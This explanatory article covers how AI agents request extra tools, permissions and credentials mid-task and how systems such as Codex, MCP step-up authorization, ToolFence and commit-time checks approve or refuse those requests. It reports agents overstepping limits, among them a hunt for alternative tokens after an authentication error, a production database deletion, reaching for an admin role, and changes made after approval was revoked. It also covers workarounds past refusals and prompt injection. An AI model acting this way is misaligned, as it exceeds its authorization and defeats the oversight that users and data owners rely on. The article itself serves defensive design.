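# AI agents that ask for new capabilities mid-task: how approval works and when it becomes a rubber stamp

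## What it means for an agent to ask for a new capability

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps, choosing at each step what to do next, such as searching a folder, running a program or sending a message. Partway through, it may find that it needs a tool, a permission or a password it doesn't have. In many current systems, it can then make a capability request, which means it stops, asks for what it needs, gives a reason, and waits for an approver, either a person or another model, to decide. Approval expands what the agent can do, and the approver may be the only check on how far.

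Suppose a company asks an agent to report on why its cloud spending, the money it pays to rent computers in other firms' data centres, rose last quarter. The agent can read the engineers' documents and a dashboard of server usage, and it can write to one folder. Halfway through, it has charted how many servers ran each week but still needs the prices, which are in the billing records. When it tries to read those records, the billing service denies it access. The agent could submit the report without the prices. It could look for a way around the restriction, such as a colleague's password in an old configuration file, but that would be overreach, an action beyond what the user's task authorized. It could also ask for access to the billing records.

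### Tools, permissions and boundaries

The model inside an agent only produces text, so it needs tools to do anything else. Tools are operations offered by the surrounding software, each with a name, a description and a list of inputs. To use one, the model writes a structured request called a tool call. The software executes the call and returns the result, which the model reads before choosing its next step. Approval happens after the model makes the request and before the software executes it. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes agent software built around this division, in which the model proposes an action and the host program authorizes and executes it.

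*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) defines a tool invocation as any model request that makes an outside system read, write, compute or transmit something. On this account, even low-risk reads need authority, though the stakes are lower. Opening the billing records, for example, would change nothing, but it might reveal discounts that the company negotiated in confidence.

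A permission allows some operations on some things, such as reading a folder without writing to it. A credential is a password, key or token that the agent's software presents to a service to prove on whose behalf it is calling. A token is a string that the service issues and later recognises. A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, networks and programs the agent can reach. The operating system or a virtual machine enforces those limits from outside the model, so text that fools the model does not remove them. An agent's tools, permissions and credentials together make up its capability, which is what it is able and allowed to do at a given moment.

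Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented as an open standard for connecting AI systems with data sources. A company with a billing service, for example, sets up an MCP server, a program that offers the service's operations as tools. An MCP client in the agent's software then connects to that server. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026.

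The Model Context Protocol (MCP) makes it easy to attach a new capability but settles little about who should approve it. According to the *Tools* (2026) section of the official specification, there "SHOULD" always be a human in the loop who can deny a tool call. In technical standards, that word marks a recommendation rather than an obligation, which would be a "MUST". The same section leaves the form of the user's involvement to whoever builds the application, and the protocol's *Authorization* section makes authorization itself optional. Jin and colleagues write that the protocol leaves it to the surrounding software to determine who authorizes an action and how the system records that decision.

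### Why the need appears mid-task

Agents have to ask for new capabilities because of the principle of least privilege, which is much older than language models. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder included it among eight design principles for secure systems in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*: every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was to limit damage, since a program that goes wrong can only misuse the privileges it holds. Misuse is also easier to investigate when there are fewer programs to audit. A companion principle, fail-safe defaults, starts from no access, so someone has to argue for each permission. They preferred this because a wrongly withheld permission is soon noticed when something stops working, whereas a wrongly granted one can go unnoticed for years.

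Applying least privilege to an ordinary program takes work, but it is possible. A payroll program does the same things every month, so an administrator can list them. An agent, however, works out its steps as it goes. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that this makes it impossible to list every permission at the start, because new sub-goals emerge during the work, the outside world changes, and the agent replans. For example, nobody who asked for the spending report knew that the usage dashboard lacked prices, and the agent found out only when it looked.

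An agent given an administrator's credential for the company's cloud account in advance could read the billing records and would never need to interrupt anyone to ask for access. It could also delete servers, either by mistake or because of a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker has planted in some text the agent reads. Wang and colleagues trace the deletion of a production database by Replit's coding agent in July 2025 to a sandbox configuration that gave write access to live resources during a development task.

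So it is sensible to give an agent few permissions at first and add more on request. But Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that the need for running programs to request changes of access "introduces much complexity into protection systems". Their example is the question of whether there is any way O'Hara could access file X. If permissions are fixed, one can answer by checking the access list. If they can change, one must also check whether O'Hara may alter the list, then whether he may alter who may alter it, and so on. Similarly, what an agent could end up doing depends on both its current permissions and the requests its approver would grant. If the approver is lenient, a tightly restricted agent can do nearly as much as an unrestricted one, with some delay.

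Their glossary even has a word for the remedy, although it never caught on. A "prescript" is a rule that must be followed before access, and its purpose is to introduce "an opportunity for human judgment about the need for access". (The glossary also defines "capability", as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to an object. That is a narrower sense than the one common in writing about agents.)

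### Four things that "access" can mean

People say that an agent "has access" to something and may mean any of several things, which come apart in practice.

Under MCP, listing tools and calling a tool are separate messages, so an agent can know that a tool exists without being able to call it. The list can change while the agent works, and a server may include only the tools permitted by the caller's scopes, which are named permissions such as "read invoices". The agent in the example might therefore see a billing tool in its list but fail when calling it, or see no billing tool and have to infer that one exists.

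An agent that holds a credential for a tool may still lack the authority to use it. Surapani and colleagues distinguish authentication, which establishes who is calling, from authorization, which determines whether this caller may do this thing. Suppose the agent runs with the finance director's token. The billing service will answer every query because the director may read everything, but it cannot check whether the director meant to delegate that access for this report. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which an intermediary uses authority that the person behind the request does not have for that particular operation. The problem gets worse with more parties, and Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, notes that authorization relationships under MCP may span several systems and organisations.

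An agent can also ask for approval of a single action, meaning one call with specific inputs. This approval is separate from the agent's authority to use the service. If the user clicks "allow" on the billing query but the agent's token lacks the required scope, the service will still reject the query. The user can also refuse a query that the service would have accepted.

A person who approves a plan is approving what the agent intends to do, before it acts. Devin, a coding agent from the company Cognition, has one checkpoint for its plan and another for the finished code changes, according to Wang and colleagues. A plan is easier to read than forty commands because it leaves out detail. Most managers would approve "Gather costs by team, compare with the previous quarter, write up the causes" at a glance, but that plan does not mention the billing records. When the agent later asks to open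 them, a manager who approved the plan might feel that the matter was already decided, or might be quite surprised. Both reactions seem reasonable, which suggests that approval of a plan is a poor basis for inferring any permission the plan does not name.

### Three kinds of request

What the agent asks for can differ a good deal in size, even where the prompt on the screen looks much the same.

The smallest request is for a single action outside the boundary. OpenAI's coding agent Codex works roughly this way. It runs commands inside the sandbox without asking and prompts the user when a command would go outside it. In the spending example, the agent would ask to run one query for each team's total cost last quarter. The approver can read the query and know what it will do if approved, at least in principle.

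A larger request is for a wider permission that lasts a while, such as read access to the billing records until the report is done. The approver is then deciding on queries that nobody has written yet. Google's Gemini CLI has a dialog for such expansions, and MCP supports them too. The MCP changelog lists "incremental scope consent", which lets a client start with narrow scopes and obtain broader ones later, among the major changes of the November 2025 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

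The largest request is for a new tool, connector or account. For example, the agent might propose connecting the Model Context Protocol (MCP) server of a billing provider that the company has never linked to it. The connector may let the agent change payment plans as well as read invoices, even though the report only requires the invoices. Jin and colleagues' list of threats includes extensions that let an agent do more than the user expected. A new tool can also give attackers a way to reach the agent. Surapani and colleagues point out that an agent both acts on a tool and reads text from it, and they give the example of an email inbox, where any stranger can send a message containing instructions. The MCP specification therefore requires clients to distrust a tool's annotations, which describe its behavior, unless they come from a trusted server.

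Interfaces tend to blur the difference between small and large requests. If a user clicks "always allow" when an agent asks to run one command, the agent gets a standing permission that outlasts the task. The user may not notice that they have granted much more than the agent asked for.

### Who or what decides

The most systematic survey of current practice, by Wang and colleagues, covers 59 academic papers, 21 production agent systems and 26 security plug-ins as of April 2026. It sorts protections that involve the user, even if only through the wording of the task, into five categories. The table shows four. The fifth, labels that mark data as trusted or untrusted, appears in eight papers and no product.

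| Mechanism | Papers (of 59) | Production systems (of 21) | Plug-ins (of 26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment: limits on files, networks and tools | 4 | 16 | 6 |
| A person approves while the agent runs | 5 | 15 | 4 |
| Rules written in advance | 13 | 14 | 8 |
| A model checks each action against the user's request | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Containment, personal approval and written rules appear 45 times in total across 21 systems, so a typical product combines about two of them. They work well together because a sandbox limits which actions need a decision, written rules cover the predictable cases, and a person decides the rest.

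A program can check some rules instantly and without interpretation, such as one that allows reading inside a single project directory. Other rules are sentences in a text file that the agent's own model reads and is supposed to follow. One product can have several layers of rules, and Wang and colleagues count five layers in production systems that depend on this self-restraint. They consider it no better than asking the agent to promise good behaviour, since the same prompt injection that misleads the agent can override the file.

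The zero in the bottom row is safer to read as a finding about one narrow design, in which every action is judged against the user's prompt, than about reviewer models in general. Wang and colleagues take it as strong evidence that people are indispensable, and write that no deployed system trusts a model alone to judge whether an action is safe. But their own appendix records that in one product, CrewAI, which they file under written rules, a second model checks the agent's output. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent and one of the 21 surveyed, also has an auto mode in which a separate reviewer model decides on actions in the user's place. The survey relies on public documentation, which may leave out other internal mechanisms.

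Their better argument, which does not depend on the count, is that the task description omits some of what an approver needs to know. Whether the finance department minds an agent seeing its negotiated discounts is a fact about the company, and a more capable model cannot infer it from the sentence "find out why cloud spending rose". Somebody has to supply it, either beforehand as a rule or when the agent makes the request. The features the 21 products share show what companies were willing to ship. They are much weaker evidence that the person at the prompt has that knowledge, or still uses it after the thirtieth question of the day, when approval fatigue sets in.

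## From request to decision, step by step

The agent in the spending example stopped when the billing service denied it access. From there, most systems follow much the same order, though some skip a step. They also differ in who decides and how much the approver sees.

### The cycle in the spending example

An agent can discover a limit by running into it, or it can know from its instructions that billing is outside its permissions and ask before trying. The error it gets may be unclear, since "not found" can mean either that the records don't exist or that the service hides them from this caller. Even an agent that recognises a permission problem may not ask for access. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident, adapted from the company's internal log, in which an agent hit an authentication error partway through a task. The agent then began looking for other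 tokens that might work, searching configuration files and environment variables, which are settings that programs read from the machine they run on.

If the agent does ask, it has to choose how much access to request. The billing account might hold hourly charges for every server, the company's contracts and its payment details, while the report needs only each team's total for two quarters. The agent could ask for just those totals, or it could ask to read the whole account, which would save a second request if the totals led to new questions.

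Then the agent states a justification, such as "The usage dashboard shows server counts but no prices, and the report needs the cost per team." The approver can check the request against this justification, but may have no easy way to tell whether it is true.

The agent's software now holds the call until the approver decides. Suppose the approver is the analyst who assigned the task, and the agent has asked to read the whole account. She can grant full access, refuse, or grant only part, such as the monthly totals without the contracts that contain the negotiated discounts. If she grants access, the agent repeats its query within the new limits and finishes the chart. If she refuses, it can submit the server counts with a note that the prices are missing.

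A partial grant only works well if the agent learns what access it received. If the software returned only "approved", the agent would plan to use access it doesn't have and soon hit the same limit again.

### Codex: asking to go beyond the sandbox

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two layers of control in Codex. The sandbox mode determines what a command can technically do, and the approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask. By default, a command on the user's own machine has no network access and can write only to the workspace, which means the project folder and some temporary folders.

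The default approval policy is "on-request", which lets the model decide when to ask. This is stricter than it sounds, because the sandbox still blocks whatever the model fails to ask about.

Suppose the spending agent is running in Codex. It writes a short script that downloads the totals from the billing service and saves them in a finance folder outside the workspace. The script can't work in the normal sandbox, since it has neither the network nor the folder. The code of Codex has three settings for a command, which a change description in *Agent IDE*, a fork of the open-source Codex code, mentions by name:

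| Setting in the code | Where the command runs | What happens to the billing script |
|---|---|---|
| UseDefault | In the normal sandbox | It fails |
| WithAdditionalPermissions | In the sandbox, with additions for this command | It works if the additions cover the billing service and the finance folder |
| RequireEscalated | Outside the sandbox | It works, and can reach whatever the user's own account can reach |

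If the script has a bug that deletes files, the middle setting limits the damage to the workspace and the finance folder, while the last one exposes everything the analyst can delete. Yet Codex treats both as overrides that call for a prompt. According to the same description, the tools that run commands reject either override unless the approval policy is "on-request". The middle setting also seems less mature. OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, which documents the interface other programs use to run Codex, marks the field for added permissions as experimental.

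That interface also determines what the approver can see. A request to run a command can include the command, the folder it would run in and a reason. The reason is optional in the message format, but OpenAI's instructions for GPT-5.1 in Codex ask the model for a one-sentence explanation whenever it wants to leave the sandbox. For network access, the prompt should show the destination and protocol, because the user may learn little from the command about where the data goes. Codex also combines simultaneous requests to the same destination, so one click may allow several waiting commands to run.

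The user can accept, decline or cancel. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* adds that users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the session. The interface also has an option to accept a command and change the written rules at the same time. These approvals differ mainly in how long they last.

#### Asking for permissions during a turn

The requests described so far are each attached to a particular command. In March 2026, OpenAI added a tool called request_permissions, which lets the agent ask for permissions during a turn, the work that follows a user's message. Until then, a running turn relied on a policy fixed for the session. The model calls the tool like any other and lists the permissions it is requesting. Codex records the pending request and passes it to the client, the program the user interacts with. Once the client returns the approved subset, Codex resumes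 the call.

So the spending agent could ask for network access to the billing service and a public price list, plus permission to write to the finance folder. The analyst might approve the billing service and the folder but not the price list. The agent would then learn which of the three permissions it had.

The word "subset" matters here. A change to the Codex code by bolinfest (2026), in *sandboxing*, enforces the rule that an approval must not grant more access than the tool requested. Codex takes the intersection of the two sets of permissions:

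> granted = requested ∩ approved

If the agent asks for one folder and the client replies with the user's entire home directory, Codex does not grant the extra access. When it compares the reply with the request, it keeps any exceptions that deny reading certain files. It also ties a relative location such as "the current folder" to the turn that produced the request, so the approval can't apply to a different folder. These checks protect against a faulty or careless client, but they don't help when the user approves a request that was too broad to begin with.

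#### Which requests reach an approver

Some requests never reach anyone. A "granular" approval policy covers five categories:

- requests to go beyond the sandbox
- commands for which a written rule demands a prompt
- prompts from MCP servers
- calls to request_permissions
- scripts that belong to skills, which are packaged instructions the agent can load

OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* describes a true-or-false setting for each. "True" lets the prompt appear, and "false" makes Codex reject the request automatically. The example in OpenAI's *示例配置*, the Chinese edition of its sample configuration, allows prompts for the first three categories and rejects the last two. Under that example, an agent could still ask to run the billing script outside the sandbox, but Codex would automatically refuse if the agent used request_permissions to ask for access to one folder. That seems backwards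 if the aim is to keep grants small, so anyone who copies the example should probably check whether they want those settings.

A prompt that does appear goes to the user by default, but the user or the company can change one setting to send it to a reviewer model instead. *Agent approvals & security* lists requests for permissions (request_permissions prompts) among the actions that the reviewer evaluates. OpenAI's *Auto-review* leaves them out of its list of triggers, but it introduces that list as a set of examples, so the two documents don't really conflict. Approvals for applications that Codex operates through Computer Use are an exception and still go to the user.

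The reviewer sees a condensed transcript, the exact request and the relevant tool results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks, though OpenAI says it rarely does. It then applies a policy based on the action's level of risk. Low-risk and medium-risk actions can proceed where the policy allows them. High-risk actions also need enough authorization from the user, and no rule may forbid them. The policy always denies critical-risk actions.

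Under such a policy, a script that copies billing totals into a local folder would probably pass. If the same script uploaded the totals to a charting website that nobody had mentioned, the reviewer should treat the upload as a possible leak of private data. Turning on the reviewer changes who answers the agent's requests but leaves the sandbox's limits the same.

### MCP: the service names the missing permission

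Suppose the analyst has approved everything Codex asked for, and Codex now calls the billing service through an MCP server. Codex's token covers usage data but not billing, so the service rejects the call despite her approval.

MCP's procedure for this situation is called step-up authorization. In the draft authorization specification of the Model Context Protocol, it goes as follows:

1. The server answers the call with the HTTP status code 403, which means "forbidden", and the error "insufficient_scope". It names the scopes that the operation needs and says where the client can find the details for obtaining authorization.
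2. The client adds those scopes to the ones it requested earlier.
3. It asks the authorization server, which issues the tokens, for a new token with the combined set. The authorization server asks the user for consent if necessary.
4. The client repeats the original call with the new token.

The client combines the scopes because the agent would lose access to usage data if its token covered only billing. The token therefore tends to cover more scopes with every round, but it works with only one MCP server. The client has to name that server when it requests the token, and every server must check that the tokens it receives were issued for it.

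In Codex, the model chooses what to request. Here the server specifies the exact scope the operation requires, so an agent's mistake about the billing system is less likely to lead to the wrong request. But the analyst can only grant scopes that the service defines. If a single "read billing" scope covers both totals and discounts, she can't grant access to the totals and withhold the discounts, however sensible that would be.

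The justification can also get lost. None of the fields the draft lists for the server's reply carries the agent's reason. The server can include a description of the error, but it doesn't have the agent's reason for requesting the prices. Unless the client adds its own explanation, the analyst may see a consent screen that names the permission but doesn't mention the report.

Under the draft, servers should name all the required scopes in one reply, because otherwise a single operation could send the user through one consent screen after another. Clients should retry only a few times and then treat the failure as permanent.

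#### Where the step can be missing

Much of this procedure is a recommendation. A client that acts for a user "SHOULD" attempt the step-up, but it may handle the error in another appropriate way. A client that acts on its own behalf, such as a nightly job with its own credentials, can give up at once. There may be no user available to answer a consent screen.

Local servers are a larger gap. Many MCP servers run on the user's own machine and exchange messages with the client through standard input and output. Under the draft, these servers should not follow this authorization procedure and should take their credentials from the environment instead. If the billing tool works that way, whoever put the credential there decided the agent's access in advance. The agent can do everything the credential allows, and nobody is asked to approve its first use of the tool.

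A server may also reject the call without naming the missing scope, since naming it is only recommended too. The error then shows that the client lacks permission but not which permission to request. These cases can look alike to the agent. The call fails, no request reaches a person, and the agent has to either deliver an incomplete report or find another way to get the prices.

### ToolFence: a refused call becomes a proposal

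*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) presents a research system in which a refusal can start a request. Before the agent begins, a separate model reads the user's request and trusted tool descriptions, then compiles a list of authorized steps. Each entry fixes the tool, the kind of effect it may have (such as reading, paying or deleting), how often the agent may use it, and where the sensitive arguments must come from. For example, if the user asks for a payment of $100 to a named recipient, the entry allows one payment of that amount to that recipient.

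A monitor then checks every call that the agent proposes. The monitor is an ordinary program with no language model in it, so no text in a web page or email can persuade it of anything. It allows a call only if four conditions hold together:

> the stage of the task fits, **and** the tool and effect match, **and** the arguments match their authorized sources, **and** at least one use remains

If a planted message tells the agent to pay the same $100 to somebody else, the tool and the amount are right, but the third condition fails.

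The initial list can easily leave out a step the task requires. In an example from Li and colleagues, a user asks the agent to reply to an email with a particular file from a cloud drive. The agent has to search the drive first, but the list may not include searching. In the spending example, a list compiled from "find out why cloud spending rose" might include the usage dashboard but omit the billing records.

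When the agent tries such a step, the monitor denies the call and records it as a pending proposal, with its exact arguments and the current stage of the task. The proposal may also request a number of uses, but it gives the agent no new authority by itself. It goes to a reviewer supplied by the host, the trusted software around the agent. In the experiments, the reviewer was a separate model. If the reviewer approves, the host issues a contract for this task, with those arguments and that number of uses.

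Even then, the call does not run until the agent proposes it again and the monitor checks it against the new contract, as it would any other call. If the call passes, the monitor reserves one use before the tool runs and deducts it once a trusted receipt confirms success. If it is unclear whether the call went through, the use stays reserved, so the agent can't send a payment twice just by retrying after a timeout.

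For the billing records, the contract might allow one query for costs by team last quarter. If the agent later needed the contract prices, it would have to submit a new proposal. This precision adds a step for the agent at every new grant and could require many reviews. To reduce them, ToolFence stores the pattern of an approved capability without its values. If a later task needs the same tool with arguments from the same kinds of sources, the host can approve the capability without asking the reviewer again. Li and colleagues report that this halves the number of reviews. It also extends the reviewer's judgement to tasks the reviewer never saw, since only the values are specific to each task.

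ToolFence did well in tests but was weaker against multi-step attacks. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-style tasks with planted instructions, attacks succeeded 21.2% of the time against an undefended agent built on the model Qwen3-max, and never when the agent used ToolFence. The agent's success on tasks without attacks fell from 66.3% to 64.3%. AgentLAB is harder because its attacks lead the agent through several legitimate steps before the harmful one becomes possible. ToolFence reduced the attack success rate there from 76.3% to 29.4%, the lowest of the eleven defences compared on that model.

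These figures measure the performance of the whole system, and the monitor's checks on arguments may explain much of its success. They don't measure how often the reviewer approves a proposal it should refuse.

### Who may approve

So far, the analyst has made nearly all the decisions, and in Codex the user is the approver by default. The user knows the task and can say whether the report needs prices. In most companies, though, the finance department owns the billing records, and an administrator decides what agents may do on the company's machines.

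Administrators mostly decide ahead of time. Codex has permission profiles, which are named sets of rules for files and networks, and OpenAI's *Permissions* explains how a company can limit its users to a list of allowed profiles. Codex then denies every profile that is not on the list, including built-in ones and any that OpenAI adds later. Administrators can also limit who or what reviews requests and replace part of the reviewer model's policy, and their settings override the user's. An administrator who never sees the request for billing data may therefore have already determined whether the analyst could approve it.

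The owner of the data takes part in approval through the service. MCP's authorization is based on OAuth, a widely used standard for delegating access, in which a client acts on behalf of a "resource owner". The draft specification doesn't define how the authorization server works internally, so it doesn't settle who has to approve a request. One billing service might let the analyst consent to anything her own account can read, while another might hold the request until someone in finance approves it, which could take a day. The agent receives the same 403 error in both cases.

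There are good reasons to keep these roles separate. The analyst knows why the agent wants the prices but may not know that a supplier's contract forbids sharing them, while finance knows about the contract but not the task. The analyst also has some reason to be lenient, because her report will be late if the request fails, while finance will have to deal with the supplier if the discounts leak.

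When all these checks are in place, the billing query runs only if the administrator's limits allow it, the user or reviewer approves it, and the service accepts the token. The checks are weaker, however, if people assume that somebody else has done the checking. For example, an analyst who sees that the agent already holds a billing credential may conclude that finance agreed to this use, when an engineer added the credential months ago for something else.

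### What happens after a refusal

An ordinary sandbox error looks to a coding agent like another technical problem to solve. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about Codex. Its main agent is optimized to complete the task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle.

Codex therefore handles a reviewer's refusal differently from an error. It gives the agent the reviewer's reason and an instruction not to pursue the same outcome through a workaround or other indirect means. The agent may continue only with a materially safer alternative, and otherwise it must stop and ask the user. Claude Code's auto mode similarly returns the refusal with an instruction to look for a safer path and not to work around the block.

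It can be hard to tell a safer alternative from a workaround. Suppose the reviewer refuses the billing script, and the agent then gets the same result by finding last quarter's totals in an old presentation to the board. That's probably fine if the reviewer was worried about the discounts, but not if finance wanted the totals kept private. The agent needs to know the reason to tell these cases apart, so a refusal should include it. A person's refusal may give the agent less information than a model's. The answers Codex offers a user include "decline" and "cancel", with no field for an explanation, so the agent has to guess the reason unless the user types it afterwards.

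The instruction is also only text that the agent reads. The sandbox still blocks whatever it blocked before, but if the agent finds a route that stays inside the sandbox, the reviewer never sees it. Trębacz and colleagues say they monitor for attempts to game the reviewer.

They also report that, in OpenAI's internal use, Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than half of refusals. In their illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 went to the reviewer, which denied seven. After four of the denials the agent continued by a safer route, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. This suggests that a refusal often does little to hold up the work, though the figures come from the developer's own staff, and the developer decided what counted as acceptable.

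#### When the refusals pile up

Both companies limit the number of refusals, in case the agent keeps trying. Codex interrupts the turn after three refusals in a row, or after ten among the last 50 reviews in that turn. Claude Code stops and asks a person after three refusals in a row or 20 in total during a session. If it is running without an interface, there is nobody to ask, so the process ends.

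Codex and Claude Code have the same limit on consecutive refusals, but their other limits behave differently over a long run. If the reviewer refused every sixth request, Codex's last 50 reviews would never include more than nine refusals, so the turn could go on indefinitely. Claude Code would stop at the 20th refusal, after about 120 reviewed actions. A fixed total is therefore better at catching an agent that probes slowly. It is also unlikely to halt a long, harmless session, because at the 0.4% false alarm rate that Anthropic reports, it would take about 5,000 harmless actions to produce 20 mistaken refusals.

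A review can also end without a decision. If it times out, Codex doesn't run the action, but it tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe. Codex also blocks the action if the review fails or returns output that Codex can't parse.

Users who disagree with the reviewer can open a list of recent refusals and approve one of them for a single retry. OpenAI limits the approval to that exact action, and the retry goes back to the reviewer, which is told that the user approved it. The reviewer can still refuse if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal. The analyst could therefore approve the billing script in her instructions and again from the list, and still not get her prices.

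## What makes a grant temporary

If the analyst approves the billing query and the service accepts it, her approval creates a grant. How much the grant allows depends on what it covers, how long it lasts, how many times the agent can use it, and which exact action it permits. A grant to "read these billing records once, in the next ten minutes" can set all four limits. A grant of "billing access" only loosely limits what the agent can reach and leaves the other three unset.

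| Limit | "Read these billing records once, in the next ten minutes" | "Billing access" |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Each team's costs for two quarters | The whole billing account, perhaps including contracts |
| How long it lasts | Ten minutes | Until someone removes it |
| How many uses | One | Any number |
| Which exact action | The query the analyst saw | Anything the service allows under that permission |

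The data a grant covers is easy to confuse with the exact action it permits. Many different queries could read each team's costs, and the agent might rewrite its query after the analyst clicks "allow". If the grant permits only the query she saw, the rewritten one needs a new approval.

The limits also depend on each other. With a ten-minute grant and no cap on uses, an agent that sends one query per second could send 600. A single-use grant with no expiry could sit unused for months and then be used for some other task.

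UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides, shows how a program can enforce such limits. The agent first prepares the exact action without running it. In the slides' example, the action publishes one make-up quiz for one student, with fixed opening and closing times. The program then computes a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if any detail of the action changes. The approval contains this digest, the approver's identity, an expiry time 15 minutes away and a nonce, which is a random value that works only once. The action runs only if three conditions hold:

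> the approval has not expired, **and** the digest still matches, **and** the nonce is unused

If the spending agent added the negotiated discounts to its query after approval, the digest would change and the program would not run it.

### Just-in-time access

Under just-in-time access, the agent has no billing credential while it works on the rest of the report. When an approved action needs one, the surrounding software obtains a credential with limits that fit the action and discards it afterwards. If a planted instruction reaches the agent while it reads the usage dashboard, the agent has no billing credential to misuse.

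Surapani and colleagues connect this approach with complete mediation, an older security principle under which a system checks every access at the point of use. The alternative is to issue a broad credential at the start and treat everything it allows as approved.

Soormally's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* describes a partial version built at the software company WunderGraph. An agent first obtains a scope for connecting to the MCP server, then another for listing its tools. To call a tool, it needs a general scope for tool calls plus the tool's own scope, such as "employees:read" for looking up staff or "employees:write" for changing their records. The agent doesn't have to start with a token that includes every scope.

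A credential issued late can still be too broad. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal incident in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only billing access. Claude tried to use a cloud role with full administrative control over the account, and the reviewer model stopped it. Such a role would be dangerous even for ten minutes, because an agent could use it to create another administrator account that never expires.

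A permission can also outlast the access tokens issued under it. OAuth lets an authorization server issue a refresh token, which the client can exchange for new access tokens without asking the user again. The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol specification explains how clients may request a refresh token, though the server can decline. If it issues one, each billing token might expire after an hour while the agent's access continues for weeks. An analyst who wants access to end with the report would also need to check for a refresh token.

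### Why expiry is not enough

When a grant expires, the agent can't run another query, but the results of earlier queries remain. The prices may already be in the report, in the agent's working context and in files it has saved. Similarly, a server the agent deleted during the grant stays deleted after it expires.

An approval can also become invalid before it expires. Finance might revoke a ten-minute approval after three minutes, or somebody might add contract prices to records that held only totals when the analyst looked.

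*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) identifies 17 failures of this sort in published security advisories for the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. All have since been fixed. In five, an approval remained in force after a change that should have ended it. In OpenClaw, for example, a user could approve running a script, and the approval would still apply after someone rewrote the script.

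In the other 12 cases, the product executed something the approval didn't cover, even though nothing had changed since the approval. In Claude Code, for example, a user could approve a plugin at one fixed version, and the software could instead use the latest code from a branch with the same name. A shorter expiry would leave less time for the five failures that involved a change, but it wouldn't prevent these 12. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so they show how approvals can fail but not how often they do across agent products.

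### Checking authority at the moment of execution

Santos-Grueiro's remedy is commit-time authorization. An action commits when its effect becomes durable, such as when a database saves a change, and this is the last point at which the system can stop it. At that point, the service must find a justification that meets five conditions:

- The grant is live and names the exact effect.
- The premises, meaning the facts on which the approval depends, are still current.
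- Any dependencies are complete, such as a required second sign-off.
- The request matches the approved effect, including its target and content.
- The path is still eligible, so nobody has cancelled that branch of the task, for example.

The conditions must also belong together:

> authorized = there is **one** justification that meets **all five** conditions

A single approval must satisfy every condition. Suppose an agent wants to change a support ticket that is now at version 8. Approval A is still live but was for version 7. Approval B was for version 8, but its owner has revoked it. A careless check could combine A's live status with B's version number and allow the change, even though no live approval covers it. Santos-Grueiro constructed this example rather than finding it in the advisories.

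#### Why a check just before the action can fail

The service has to check the conditions and make the change in one indivisible step. Santos-Grueiro tested software that looked up the approval and the ticket separately before writing. The software caught approvals that the owner had withdrawn before the lookup, but when the owner withdrew approval between the lookup and the write, the unauthorized change went through in all 15 runs.

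Checking approval and making the change in one indivisible step is harder when finance runs the approval system and somebody else runs the billing service. Santos-Grueiro has the approval system issue a reservation, a single-use grant for the exact effect with a short expiry. The service making the change uses up the reservation in the same step. A reservation can still be valid after a revocation, so the original problem remains on a smaller scale until the reservation expires.

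The final permission to act can expire very quickly, since no person or model has to do anything between its issue and its use. In a test across two cloud machines, with 16 workers changing separate records, 96.75% of operations finished within 100 milliseconds. With a limit of 300 milliseconds, at least 99.69% finished in every repetition. A ten-minute grant is therefore mostly time for the agent to plan.

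#### What agents do when their authority changes

Even a capable agent may not notice by itself that an approval has been revoked. Santos-Grueiro tested five models on 18 tasks that involved lasting changes to local services. The agents' instructions allowed a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions. The agent then received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for checking the status.

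The table counts runs in which the agent completed its task by making an unauthorized change. In these runs, the service itself did not check whether the agent had authority.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
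| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

(Claude Fable 5 has smaller totals because Anthropic's own filters refused some of the runs.)

The numbers in the "no signal" column are high partly because the design gave agents no way to discover some of the revocations. But an agent's ordinary tools could have revealed 14 of the 36 changes, and GPT-5.6 Sol still completed the task without authority in eight of those cases, and Gemma in 13.

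The status tool mainly helped GPT-5.6 Sol, which checked the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked in only 12. Notices worked much better, at least for the three stronger models. The tasks were synthetic and each ran once per condition, so the exact rates probably wouldn't carry over to real work.

Even a model that always heeds notices can't act on one that arrives too late. LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, shows the model the current state when it requests a change. Once the change is approved, LangChain executes it without checking the state again or giving the model another turn. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, 28 changes went through this way after the owner had withdrawn approval or changed the facts. In matching runs with a commit-time check, the software blocked all 28.

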